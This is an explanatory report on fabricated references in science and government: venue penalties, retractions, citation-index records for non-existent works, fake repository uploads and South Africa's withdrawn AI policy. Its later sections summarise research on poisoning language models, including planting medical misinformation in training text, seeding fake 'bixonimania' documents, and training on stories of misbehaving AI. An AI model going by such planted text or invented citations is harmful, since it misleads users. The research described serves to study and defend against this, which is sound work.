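arXiv has used the penalty, but it doesn't seem to have published how often. 澎湃新闻 reports that it banned a group of authors in May over hallucinated references, without giving a number. The fullest account of the procedure comes from Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, in CERN Courier (2026), a physics magazine. arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm, and readers can file complaints about papers that have already appeared.

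Sigurðsson also described a milder second stage of the penalty than Dietterich had announced. After the year's suspension, an author can ask for reinstatement. In some cases, depending on the original offence, arXiv will then require the author's papers to have passed peer review, but typically only the next three. The harshest criticism of the May announcement was about the length of the penalty. Economist Writing Every Day, an economics blog, argued that a permanent peer-review requirement amounts to a lifetime ban on posting preprints. If arXiv usually acts as Sigurðsson described, most suspended authors can eventually post preprints again.

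Submissions have kept rising. arXiv received about 30,000 papers a month from March to July 2026 and 40,363 in September, twice as many as two years earlier. The September papers also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Avasthi (2026). On 1 October arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month, including rejected ones. It still received 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Sigurðsson admitted that the limit had also delayed good papers, and nearly 4,000 papers were waiting to appear when 澎湃新闻 published its story.

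Avasthi objects that the limit rations science according to how much time arXiv's volunteers have, just as AI tools are letting researchers produce real results faster. Victor Galitski, of the University of Maryland, thinks the limit is too easy to evade, because co-authors can take turns submitting.

These numbers don't show whether the ban has made authors more careful. That would take a comparison of the rate of invented references on arXiv before and after May 2026, and nobody seems to have published one.

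### Whether the penalties are fair

The NeurIPS board stated, correctly, that bad references don't necessarily invalidate a paper. A proof can be valid even if its bibliography is garbled. Jessica Hullman, the computer scientist who wrote *Machine learning research is not serious research*, objects to what the statement encourages. Hullman argues that because authors cite earlier work to support their claims, a conference should treat invented references as it would invented experimental results, regardless of how many there are or whether the paper's conclusions hold.

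The comparison with experimental results goes too far, since many references have no bearing on what a paper found, but Hullman's argument about incentives doesn't depend on it. If a conference says that fabricated references may not matter, authors have less reason to check their citations. So Hullman cares little whether NeurIPS corrects or retracts the affected 2025 papers, as long as it makes clear that it won't tolerate fabricated references in future.

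Hullman also describes a friend who, just before a deadline, gave a model a complete and correct set of references and asked it to fix minor formatting. The model added a paper that did not exist and listed the friend as one of its authors, alongside several famous researchers. The friend submitted the paper without noticing. Under ACL's strict rule, the friend would lose the paper, just like someone who had read no sources.

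Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, thinks such mistakes deserve something like a speeding ticket. In *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026), he argues that errors creep in when many co-authors pass a draft back and forth, and that some authors' time is too valuable to spend checking every citation. The second argument is weak now that free software can do most of the checking. An author with 40 references may have to look up only a handful.

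Miller also says that citing a real work for a claim it doesn't support is much worse than citing a work that doesn't exist, because an invented reference is so obviously wrong that it does no damage. The first claim is often true. Unsupported citations are more common in medicine than invented ones, and harder to catch. Venues punish invented references more heavily partly because the invention is easy to prove. But an invented reference is obvious only to someone who looks it up, and the studies of published papers show that authors, reviewers and editors often don't.

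David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University who works on research integrity, disagrees with Miller and says that authors who can't be bothered to check their references can't be trusted to check their data. His claim is plausible but untested. Stephen Vainker, an independent researcher who has reported suspected cases in education journals, calls a one-year ban lenient.

Co-authors are the hardest cases for a ban. arXiv normally holds everyone listed on a paper responsible for all of it. If 2% of papers contained an invented reference and these errors were spread at random, a researcher who co-authors 20 papers a year would have a 33% chance of being on at least one affected paper that year. The errors aren't spread at random, and a careful group will run a much lower risk, but a senior scientist with many collaborators can't personally check every bibliography.

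Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that joint responsibility applies only to people who agreed to be authors. Listing someone as an author without their knowledge is serious misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the institutions involved. arXiv won't suspend every member of a physics collaboration with thousands of members over one paper. It leaves the collaboration to find and punish whoever posted the paper, though it may suspend that person too. Such cases have already occurred several times, including some in which outsiders listed a collaboration as an author. The exception doesn't cover smaller groups, so everyone on a five-author paper can be banned.

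Some critics doubt that arXiv can enforce the rule. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson of Northwestern University says that if arXiv pursues every case, its staff will have to judge thousands a year and answer the appeals, but if it pursues only a few, authors will have little to fear. A rough calculation supports his point about the workload. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of arXiv papers with a few unmatched references had risen by 3.6 percentage points. At 30,000 submissions a month, that would be about 1,100 papers a month, each needing a section chair's confirmation.

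arXiv may not intend to pursue them all. Sigurðsson replied to critics on X that some of the papers arXiv rejects are "really really egregious" and that the extra penalties are largely meant to stop the people behind them from trying again and again. Anna Abalkina, a research-integrity campaigner at the Free University of Berlin, welcomes the ban as a measure against paper mills. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told *Nature* of informal evidence that a small number of people produce much of the low-quality AI material. If so, banning them could save the moderators a lot of work.

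A ban aimed at people who submit junk every week would do less about invented references, because Zhao and colleagues found most of these spread over many papers, in manuscripts that arXiv had accepted. Most authors who cite invented references have made one or two mistakes. They are more likely to respond to a free reference checker, or to the fear of losing a paper, than to the ban.

Natalie Khalil, who founded a company that sells AI-assisted peer review, objected that banned researchers will post their work elsewhere. Dietterich answered that this doesn't oblige arXiv to host it. Both points are right, which is why Dietterich also wants platforms to work together. ICML's list of offenders is a small step in that direction, but sharing names between venues would make a wrongful finding much more damaging.

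False alarms matter more as penalties get heavier. A mistaken flag wastes a few minutes if it leads to a polite query, but it can disrupt a career if it leads to a ban. ICLR, ACL and arXiv all require people to confirm what the software finds, and arXiv and ICLR allow appeals. None of them seems to have published how many appeals succeeded, which would give outsiders some idea of how often the human checkers were also wrong.

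### Papers already in print

Publishers have been much slower to deal with papers they have already published. According to Particle News, Topaz and colleagues reported in their *Lancet* audit that about 98.4% of the affected biomedical papers had not been retracted. That leaves about 45 retractions among 2,810 papers.

The figure looks worse than it is. Many of the papers were only months old when the audit ended in February 2026, and journals often take longer than that to investigate. Most had only one or two invented references, and some editors would consider retraction excessive for so few. The audit also used software that most journals didn't have when they accepted these papers. The figure still suggests that journals seldom find such references on their own after publication, and that most readers of an affected paper will see no warning.

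Journals usually act because a reader complains. Problems with the *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* article on mental health after bowel surgery were discovered when a clinician in Sheffield couldn't find two of its references and asked the hospital's librarian, Jessica Waite, for help. Waite looked in the journals where the two papers should have been, found completely different papers there, and then searched for the rest of the references.

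The author's attempts to fix the references show why a journal can't just accept a new bibliography. Retraction Watch could verify only four of the 21 sources on the author's first replacement list. After supplying a second list, the author said the article's content and claims remained unchanged. If an author can replace nearly every reference without changing the content, readers can't tell whether the sources shaped the claims or the author found them afterwards. Tay reports that the article has since been retracted.

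Springer Nature also retracted a book on machine learning. According to Tay, the publisher could not verify 25 of the book's 46 references and said in the retraction notice that it no longer had confidence in the book's reliability. The publisher didn't have to show that any of the book's claims about machine learning were false, because with more than half the references in doubt, readers had no good way to check the text against its sources.

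In a larger case, in education research, the British Educational Research Association removed 19 papers in May 2026, according to Grove, who also reports that Vainker wants it to retract more. The association says that referencing errors don't always mean an author used AI, and that its editors judge each case by how severe the errors are and where they appear.

The dental paper that cited Cabanac had a milder outcome, since its journal only corrected the reference.

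### Correction or retraction

A journal can correct the reference and leave the paper's findings available, or retract the paper, which means readers should not rely on it at all. Guillaume Cabanac told Naddaf and Quill that publishers should first issue an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers during an investigation, and then correct or retract the paper. Mohammad Hosseini says a journal must publish at least a correction, even if the findings are unaffected and the authors disclosed their use of AI.

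The choice between correction and retraction should depend mainly on whether there was ever a real source. AutoSciDACT was meant to cite a preprint that its researchers could name, so a correction would restore the intended reference. When authors can't name a source, a replacement found later makes the paper look better supported than it was when they wrote it. If the claim is minor, the journal could delete the claim and the reference. If the paper's argument depends on the claim, or if the paper is a literature review whose references are its data, a retraction is easier to justify.

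Corrections seem to get less checking than they need. A journal should check that the new reference supports the sentence that cites it, which the new reference in the dental paper did not. It should also check the rest of the bibliography, because one invented reference makes others more likely. The correction notice should identify the removed reference so that people who have already copied it can find out that it was false.

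Retraction can bury sound results because of one careless reference, and some institutions now penalize it. India's national research funder will soon require grant applicants to declare their retractions from the past five years, and the country's university rankings will mark down institutions with many retractions. Sholto David, who investigates faulty research papers, told Grove that such penalties might discourage universities from retracting their own bad research. They might also lead authors to fight every retraction and press for a correction instead.

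Preprint servers have fewer options. arXiv treats a posted paper as part of the permanent record and won't normally delete it, but it can withdraw the paper or add a warning to the comments on its page. Authors can also post a corrected version. Similarly, ICML lets authors revise an accepted conference paper after the meeting, before the final proceedings appear, but it also publishes the version they originally submitted, so readers can still see any bad reference that was fixed.

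A correction or retraction does not automatically reach the people whose names were misused. In March 2026 the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to six scholars whom an article had falsely cited, apologised, and told them that the journal was retracting the article. One of them, the Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson, told Retraction Watch (*Above and beyond*, 2026) that most hallucinated citations probably never come to light. The messages took the editor little effort and gave the scholars a chance to check whether the false works had been added to their publication records.

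## Search indexes, AI research tools and training data

When a journal corrects a bad reference, it changes only its own copy. By then a citation index may have stored the original entry, other authors may have copied it, and an AI tool may have found it in a web search. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) traces how one invented reference spread this way. The reference credits two real researchers, Williamson and Piattoeva, with a work neither wrote, although they had published on similar subjects in 2019 and 2020. Google Scholar listed the work with 43 citations.

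### How an invented work gets a record

As Tay explains, a citation index extracts the entries from papers' reference lists, tries to match each one to a work it already holds, and counts the matches as citations. If an entry matches nothing, the index can ignore it or, as Google Scholar does, create a new record from it. This **citation-only record**, which Google Scholar labels "CITATION", has a title and a citation count but no abstract and no underlying document. Its authors and date may be wrong because those details come from other papers' reference lists. Tay suspects that Google Scholar waits until several papers have cited a work before creating a record.

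Many of these records stand for real works that Google Scholar can't reach, such as books that exist only in print. Tay's own blog posts have such records. The label is therefore a reason to check whether a work exists, but it doesn't show that the work is invented. However, Zhao and colleagues found that these records have become much more common since 2024.

Xu and colleagues describe a hard-to-classify reference in a 2024 security paper. The reference is to an article on using heat maps to detect malicious changes to computer chips, supposedly published in *Computer Applications in Engineering Education*. Google Scholar has a citation-only record for it, and the same group of researchers keeps citing it. But the journal's archive contains no such article, and the volume and page numbers don't fit the year. Xu and colleagues suggest that the group may be citing an internal paper that outsiders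 can't see.

In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues found that 69 of more than 3,200 papers, mostly on AI in education, had at least one reference they could not verify. They were most surprised that a non-existent article can be found in Google Scholar once other papers cite it. An author who searches for the title then sees a result with a citation count, which makes the work look established.

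Wrong references then spread because authors copy them from each other. Tay cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury, based on repeated misprints, that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. They found only 45 different misprints among 196 misprinted citations of one famous physics paper, so most of the authors had presumably copied the entry from someone else. This shows that people copy references, but someone who copies a reference may still have read the paper. Xu and colleagues found the same habit in AI research, where the wrong title for AugMix has 220 citations in Google Scholar.

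Library systems, reference managers and academic social networks then spread the record by reusing this kind of data. Some journal platforms automatically link each reference to the reader's library, which may display what looks like a normal catalogue page for a work that does not exist and offer to order a copy.

An index that creates no such records may still attach an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title if its matching rules are too loose. The real paper is then credited with a citation it didn't receive, and the invented reference appears to have been verified.

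### How repeated mentions fool a search tool

Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the Williamson and Piattoeva work. It replied that the work existed and gave as its source a page from another journal, which had also cited the invented reference. The paid version sometimes found the social media post that had exposed the reference and concluded that the work was fake, but its answer changed with the wording of the question. OpenAI has released much stronger models since, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on them.

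A search tool that treats repeated mentions of a work as evidence that it exists can make the same error as a hurried author. Several mentions are good evidence only if each person who mentioned the work had seen it. If 43 papers copied the entry from one another, they count as one mention. A search tool can't easily detect the copying, because a copied reference looks exactly like one from an author who read the work.

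Specialised research tools such as Consensus and Undermind avoid most fabricated references by searching a fixed collection of papers and using ordinary software instead of the language model to write the references. The software gives each paper it finds a code, such as R1, and the model cites papers only by these codes. A program then checks that every code belongs to a paper the search returned and replaces it with the full reference from the database.

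Tay later checked 100 references from these two tools. A checking service confidently matched 93, of which 14 had small errors such as the wrong year. It flagged the other seven, but all were real works. Finding no fabricated references in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the uncertainty is larger still because references from the same few reports are not independent. The result does agree with the tools' design and with two small studies from 2024.

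The code check confirms only that a paper came from the index. If a false record gets into Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex, the tools will cite it with a correct link. Tay reports that neither index seems to display references it can't match, which keeps out records based only on citations. Fake works that exist as documents are harder to keep out.

### Fictitious authors with real DOIs

Brzozowski and Chung (*The Ghost Couple*, 2026) found a large batch of such works by searching websites and academic databases for names that language models often make up. To identify these names, they asked various versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini to invent experts, using 30 prompts of each type. One 2025 version of Claude named its expert "Elena Vasquez" about two-thirds of the time, and when asked for two people it often paired her with "Marcus Chen". Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" in 93% of answers.

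Their main finding comes from Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* points out that anyone with a free account can upload a document there and get a DOI. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo for two journal titles that had appeared beside the invented names, *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*. They found 1,661 records, of which six were real papers with a publisher's DOI. The other 1,655 had Zenodo DOIs and no link to any published version.

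Uploaders gave these records publication dates from 2020 to 2023. But DataCite, the organisation that registers Zenodo's DOIs, stamps each record with a date that uploaders can't change, and 99% of those dates were in March and April 2026. That is more than 25 records a day for two months, which suggests an automated process. Both journals have websites that publish PDFs, but neither journal has an entry in Crossref, and the DOIs on the websites don't resolve.

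The evidence for false dates and dubious journals is strong. The evidence that none of the authors exist is weaker, because Brzozowski and Chung classified the records by journal and DOI and didn't investigate each person. "Elena Vasquez" was the most frequent author name even though they hadn't searched for it, but it appears on only 77 of the 1,655 records. The next most frequent, "Liam Chen", is not a name that the models favoured in their tests. Real people also have these names.

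Unlike invented references, these records point to documents that exist, although the articles are fake. The DOI works and the title matches, so an automatic checker would probably approve a citation to one. To detect the fake, a person would have to look for the journal or notice that the DOI was registered years after the article's stated publication date.

By May 2026 Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 records, and Brzozowski and Chung found no sign that real papers had begun to cite them. They found two papers in Semantic Scholar by "Elara Voss", a name GPT models often generate, and one of the two had a valid DOI from a conference in North Macedonia. So fake authors can get into the index, but the mass contamination their paper's title suggests hasn't happened yet.

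In Tay's case, two of the papers citing the Williamson and Piattoeva work are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that a person made the original mistake, perhaps by merging two real works. Tay warns that the citing papers come from very poor sources and that their dates may be wrong. The false dates discovered on Zenodo make that doubt look reasonable. The phantom article by "Van der Geer" and the non-existent "Heimdallr" paper are better evidence that references can be invented without a language model, since authors had cited both before ChatGPT existed.

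### How papers get into training data

AI developers get much of their training text from Common Crawl, a small non-profit that has been copying web pages since 2008. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) puts its free archive at more than 9.5 petabytes, though that is only a small part of the web. Its crawler copies papers when it visits a journal or repository. Developers also download papers in bulk from arXiv and PubMed Central, two of the collections in which Zhao and colleagues found invented references.

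Before training, developers usually filter out pages in unwanted languages, spam, badly extracted text and near-copies of the same document. These filters don't check whether references exist, so a fluent paper with one invented reference passes them all. Removing duplicate papers also doesn't help when the same invented reference appears in two different papers.

In one known example of filtering, Meta removed both real and invented references by deleting the bibliographies from the arXiv papers it prepared for its first LLaMA model in 2023. The citations in the text remained, as did any copies of the bibliographies that Common Crawl had collected from other sites. It is unclear how widely other developers do this, because most no longer publish the details of their training data.

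### What models have learned from false text

Zhao and colleagues predict a feedback loop in which future models learn today's invented references, but they don't test it. Brzozowski told 404 Media that the fictitious names are already returning to models through web text, but this is also an opinion. Tay doubts that such errors affect what models write, since the errors make up a tiny fraction of the training text, but says nobody seems to have tested this either. The evidence so far comes from other kinds of false text.

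The best-documented example is the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two papers from the 1950s in *Bacteriological Reviews*. Software that scanned the pages joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase reappeared in two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it.

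Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the phrase by giving them passages from the original papers and asking for the next words. GPT-3 consistently continued with "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-3.5 gave the phrase in all 17 of its most probable continuations. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about each model's training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

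This is good evidence that a model can absorb a scanning error. It also weakens Tay's argument, since the phrase must have been very rare when OpenAI trained GPT-3. But the test used passages from the papers that contained the error, so it may show only that the model had memorised those pages. It doesn't show that a model would use the phrase when someone asks about microscopes. An invented reference might likewise reappear only when a user's text closely resembles the paper that first printed it.

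In a second example, from earlier work, Brzozowski and colleagues compared models before and after extra training on documents that Claude had written. The retrained models kept producing the fictional name "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" in five unrelated subjects. Claude had used the name for its standard made-up expert, and the models had learned it from the documents. The training text was entirely artificial and repeated the name often, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a name that appears once in a million papers.

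In the most widely reported experiment, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team posted two blog articles and two preprints in early 2024 about "bixonimania", an invented eyelid condition supposedly caused by screens. The preprints included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and, in at least one, a statement that the entire paper was made up. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, by April Microsoft's Copilot was describing it as a rare condition, Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms fitted.

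Osmanovic Thunström says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that a chatbot given only the symptoms first suggested other causes, such as allergies, and suggested bixonimania, the made-up disease, after ruling those out. A peer-reviewed paper then cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this paper made chatbots treat the disease as more credible.

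She designed the experiment to show how web text passes through Common Crawl into models, but the timing suggests that the chatbots found the articles through live search. Developers normally stop collecting training text months before releasing a model, so a model available in April 2024 probably did not train on articles from that spring. Copilot also routinely searched the web. The experiment therefore shows that four documents can mislead a search-based chatbot. Showing an effect on training would require questioning later models with search switched off, but by now those models have also trained on news stories that call the disease a hoax.

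In data-poisoning experiments, researchers control the training text directly. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced as little as 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation, and the model became more likely to give harmful answers. However, the planted articles repeated the same few false messages.

Invented references mostly don't repeat, because a model's guesses vary from one request to the next. Xu and colleagues measured how stable references were across repeated requests, and the highest average for any model was 0.58 for genuine references and 0.23 for invented ones. The thousands of invented references each month therefore have thousands of different titles, most of which appear in only one paper. Models are most likely to learn the few that other authors copy, but even these compete with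 real works that are cited more often. The real works that models suggested in Naser's test typically had hundreds of citations, while the invented one that Tay followed had 43.

Tay proposes testing directly whether well-known phantom references turn up in models' answers more often than expected. A careful version would compare invented titles that several papers cite with newly invented titles in the same style. If models without search gave the cited titles higher probabilities, the models would have learned those titles from the literature. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

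### Text about AI

Training data also includes writing on AI consciousness and AI risk, and how that writing describes AI can change how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying how much of the text described AI systems behaving well or badly. In tests, extra stories of misbehaving AI made the models choose harmful actions more often, while extra stories of well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%.

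That experiment varied how the text portrayed AI but not whether the works cited were real, and no published experiment on AI-themed training text seems to have tested this. A false reference would probably make little difference to the text's influence, because the models responded to large amounts of text with a consistent message. An essay claiming that AI systems will deceive people would presumably have much the same influence whether its bibliography was real or invented.

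### Why model collapse is a different problem

Zhao and colleagues support their prediction by citing *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), a *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues. Shumailov's team trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and had it write new text. They trained the next model on that output and repeated the process for several generations. The text got steadily worse, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

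The main cause is that each generation loses rare things. Suppose that one real paper accounts for one in every 10,000 references in the training text, and that the model writes 10,000 references of its own. Even if it copies the frequencies perfectly, the chance that the paper doesn't appear at all is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

A model trained only on that output can't learn about the missing paper, and neither can any of its successors.

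The experiment was unusually severe because each generation's text replaced the text before it. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text, the models deteriorated only a little. Developers add new text to a large stock of older text, most of it written by people. Invented references were also well under 1% of all references in three of the four collections that Zhao and colleagues audited. Learning invented references would also differ from model collapse, because the model would gain rare false facts rather than lose rare true ones.

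Genuine references may carry more risk of something like collapse than fabricated ones, though this too is a conjecture. Models mostly suggest papers that are already famous. If authors accept those suggestions, they will cite obscure papers less often, and those papers will appear even less in the training data of later models.

### The cost of cleaning up

Marking retracted works is the easiest remedy. A search tool can check a list of retractions each time it answers and leave those papers out, but a model already trained on a paper keeps what it learned until the developer trains a new model. The larger problem is that journals had retracted fewer than 2% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit, so even perfect marking would have missed the rest.

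Google Scholar could remove its citation-only records. That would stop an invented work from collecting a citation count, but it would also remove the records of many real books, reports and foreign-language articles, and their authors would lose credit for being cited. Users can already hide these records in their own searches. Tay suggests a milder change: adding a warning or showing where the record came from. Google Scholar could note that it has found only citations to the document, not the document itself, and link to the first paper that cited it. This would take little effort and keep the records of real works.

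Zenodo could check the journal and date that an uploader enters against Crossref's records. In Brzozowski and Chung's search, all six real papers had a publisher's DOI and none of the other 1,655 did. In other cases, the check would also flag honest researchers, such as someone uploading an old article from a small journal that never registered DOIs. Zenodo could avoid most of these mistakes by holding back only accounts that upload dozens of records without a publisher's DOI.

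Developers could also delete unmatched references before training. At the checker accuracy in the earlier example, they would delete about 3.5 genuine references for every invented one. That ratio would be unacceptable if authors were punished for unmatched references, but it matters much less here, because many other papers cite the well-known works. The lost references would mainly be to works that databases cover badly, including forum posts and reports on AI risk. The sentence that cited a deleted reference would also stay in the training text, so the model would still learn the claim.

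## Invented references in government and consultancy reports

Government departments and consultancies have published invented references too. An official or consultant may use a chatbot while drafting a report and leave its false references in, or may take a claim from a published paper without knowing that the paper's source for it doesn't exist. In most known cases, the writers seem to have generated the false references themselves. But in the best-documented case, South Africa's draft AI policy, a senior official has suggested that the false references came from another document.

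### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for public comment, and the government published it on 10 April 2026. The 86-page draft had 67 references, at least six of them to works that do not exist, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*.

A member of the public, Tyronne McCrindle, reported the problem. He runs Article One, an organisation that promotes public participation in government, and had asked the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, to extend the comment period. Days later, he recounts in *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*, someone told him that the reference list included a fictitious journal. He looked more closely and identified six sources that seemed to be fabricated. When the minister's office said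 it couldn't commit to an extension, he wrote back and reported them.

That was on 24 April. According to TechCentral, a South African technology site, the news site News24 published its own investigation the next day, which found that the policy credited several authors with work on topics they had never written about. Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he says the most plausible explanation is that "AI-generated citations were included without proper verification".

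An automatic checker would have flagged many genuine references along with the false ones. Of the last 38 entries in the reference list printed in the Government Gazette (2026), 14 are comments that companies, universities and individuals sent in on an earlier version of the policy. Academic databases don't hold such documents, and readers outside the department couldn't easily check them either, since McCrindle had to ask the minister for copies. Another entry cites the third edition of a standard AI textbook but dates it 2021, when the fourth was already out, which looks like ordinary carelessness.

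The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told a parliamentary committee on 26 May that two officials, by then suspended, had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document. Nobody had disclosed this during drafting. But when the committee asked what had caused the problem, she said the references came from a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. The committee's chairperson asked whether the false references had really passed from that document into South African policy. Jordan-Dyani didn't confirm it and said the investigation was still looking into the matter.

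Anyone with the Chilean document could settle this by looking for the six titles in it. Translation could explain why a search for a real work fails, but not why the named authors had never worked on the subject. ChatGPT might also have altered genuine references while translating or editing, as a model did to the reference list of Jessica Hullman's friend. Until the department publishes its findings, Malatsi's explanation is more likely, though the Chilean document may have contributed.

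Committee members doubted that two people could be responsible for a failure that had survived drafting, internal review and approval. Malatsi accepted that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". The news site iAfrica points out that the rest of the Cabinet and the president had also approved the draft. Schutters (2026) reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that by September Malatsi was saying he had given the department very robust feedback from the first draft onwards. That may well be true, since a minister can review every proposal in a policy without checking its sources.

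By the time of the May hearing, Malatsi had appointed a panel of seven outside experts, chaired by Benjamin Rosman of an AI institute at the University of the Witwatersrand. The panel's tasks include assessing the evidence and references behind the policy. Its members are unpaid and only advise, so the department still drafts the policy. Jordan-Dyani also promised internal rules on disclosing AI use and validating AI output, and said the department wanted stronger checks than self-disclosure.

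Rewriting the policy has taken longer than planned. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published its formal notice, *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), on 12 June. At that point it aimed to send a new draft to Cabinet by November and publish it for comment in January 2027, according to ITWeb (2026). By late October it was promising a draft for Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*.

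In November, the officials rewriting the policy told members of parliament that they had no mandate to brief them, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). In May, the department had hoped to finish the disciplinary process within 60 days, but it doesn't seem to have announced the outcome.

### Other governments and their consultants

South Africa's Department of Home Affairs had a larger problem at about the same time. News24 found more than 100 fabricated references in its white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees, which the Cabinet had approved on 3 April. The body of the paper didn't cite any of them. TechCentral reports that, according to the department's initial review, someone seems to have generated the list and attached it after the text was finished.

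Home Affairs suspended two officials but stood by the white paper, arguing that the false references did not materially affect its measures. This is believable, because a work that the text never mentions can't have supported anything in it. But the reference list gave readers the impression that the department had consulted more than 100 works that don't exist. Journalists had examined only the white paper, but the department also hired a law firm to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

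In May 2025 a US government commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not seem to exist. One supposed author, the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, said she had not written the paper credited to her. The White House issued a corrected version and said the substance of the report still stood. It blamed "formatting issues", but these can't explain a citation to a paper that Keyes says she didn't write.

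Invented references have also appeared in reports that governments commissioned from consultants. Deloitte charged Australia's employment department about A$440,000 for a review of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited non-existent works and contained a made-up quotation attributed to a court judgment. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used a GPT-4o system, and the government said the recommendations had not changed.

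A month later *The Independent*, a news outlet in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, reported at least four false references in a health workforce plan the province had bought from Deloitte. Deloitte Canada said it had used AI to support a small number of citations. It promised to correct the references and stood by its recommendations.

In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) reported AI hallucinations in a KPMG publication about AI. The article also includes a warning from GPTZero that hallucinated citations are increasing. GPTZero's checker also flags many genuine references, so a count based only on its flags would need checking by hand.

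Two days later, *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) listed five cases in which AI-generated text or references had embarrassed governments. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, especially since they include only those that somebody noticed. Journalists and campaigners are more likely to read the bibliography of a controversial national policy than that of a routine report.

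### Reviews and clinical guidelines

A report can also pick up a false claim from the published literature, even if its writers never use a chatbot. Clinical guidelines, which advise doctors on treatment, are the obvious concern. Their writers rely heavily on review articles, and Topaz and colleagues found more invented references per paper in reviews than in other articles. They warn that a guideline citing a partly fabricated paper compromises the whole chain of evidence behind a treatment decision, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The warning describes a possible harm and doesn't identify a guideline that has been affected.

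"The whole chain" also overstates the risk. A review with one invented reference among 50 may have 49 real ones, and the guideline may rely on a different part of the review. In a systematic review, researchers take results from each study they include, so they would normally discover that a trial doesn't exist when they tried to open it, unless they had also let a model supply the results. A narrative review is more vulnerable because its author can summarise a finding and attach a reference without extracting any data.

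A rough calculation shows how large the risk might be. Suppose the authors of a guideline take ten claims from recent biomedical papers without checking the papers' sources, and each claim rests on one reference. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in such papers were invented in August 2025. The chance that at least one of the ten claims rests on an invented reference is then

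1 − (1 − 0.0027)¹⁰ ≈ 2.7%

Misquotation is a bigger danger than fabricated references. In medical articles, 8.0% of citations seriously misrepresent their source. If guideline authors made such mistakes equally often, a set of ten citations would have a 57% chance of including at least one. Guideline authors may well be more careful, and both calculations treat errors as independent. Checking each claim against the original study would catch both misquotations and fabricated references.

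Topaz and colleagues also recommend adding information about a paper's integrity to its database record. This would help guideline writers. Publishers have not yet acted on most of the affected papers, and readers of those papers have no other warning.

AI policy writers face a similar risk if they take a claim from a survey or preprint without opening the source it cites. They often have less protection than guideline writers, since a policy team may not do a systematic review. If the Chilean document did contain South Africa's false references, it would be an example of this, except that the references would have come from another official document instead of a journal article.

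### Embarrassment, delay and bad decisions

None of these cases shows a government choosing a different AI policy because it believed an invented reference. South Africa's government did change its plans, but in response to the discovery that references were false. To show that the references had affected the policy, someone would have to find a proposal that depended on a statement citing one of them, and show that officials would otherwise have proposed something else.

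The South African case damaged the government's reputation and caused a long delay. Malatsi called the affair a massive embarrassment, and a spokesperson for the African National Congress, which governs in coalition with Malatsi's party, called it "catastrophic". Neither was commenting on the policy's merits. The delay is a more practical harm, since the public could comment on a draft in April 2026 and won't see another until after March 2027 at the earliest. Malatsi had wanted to avoid a long period without a policy.

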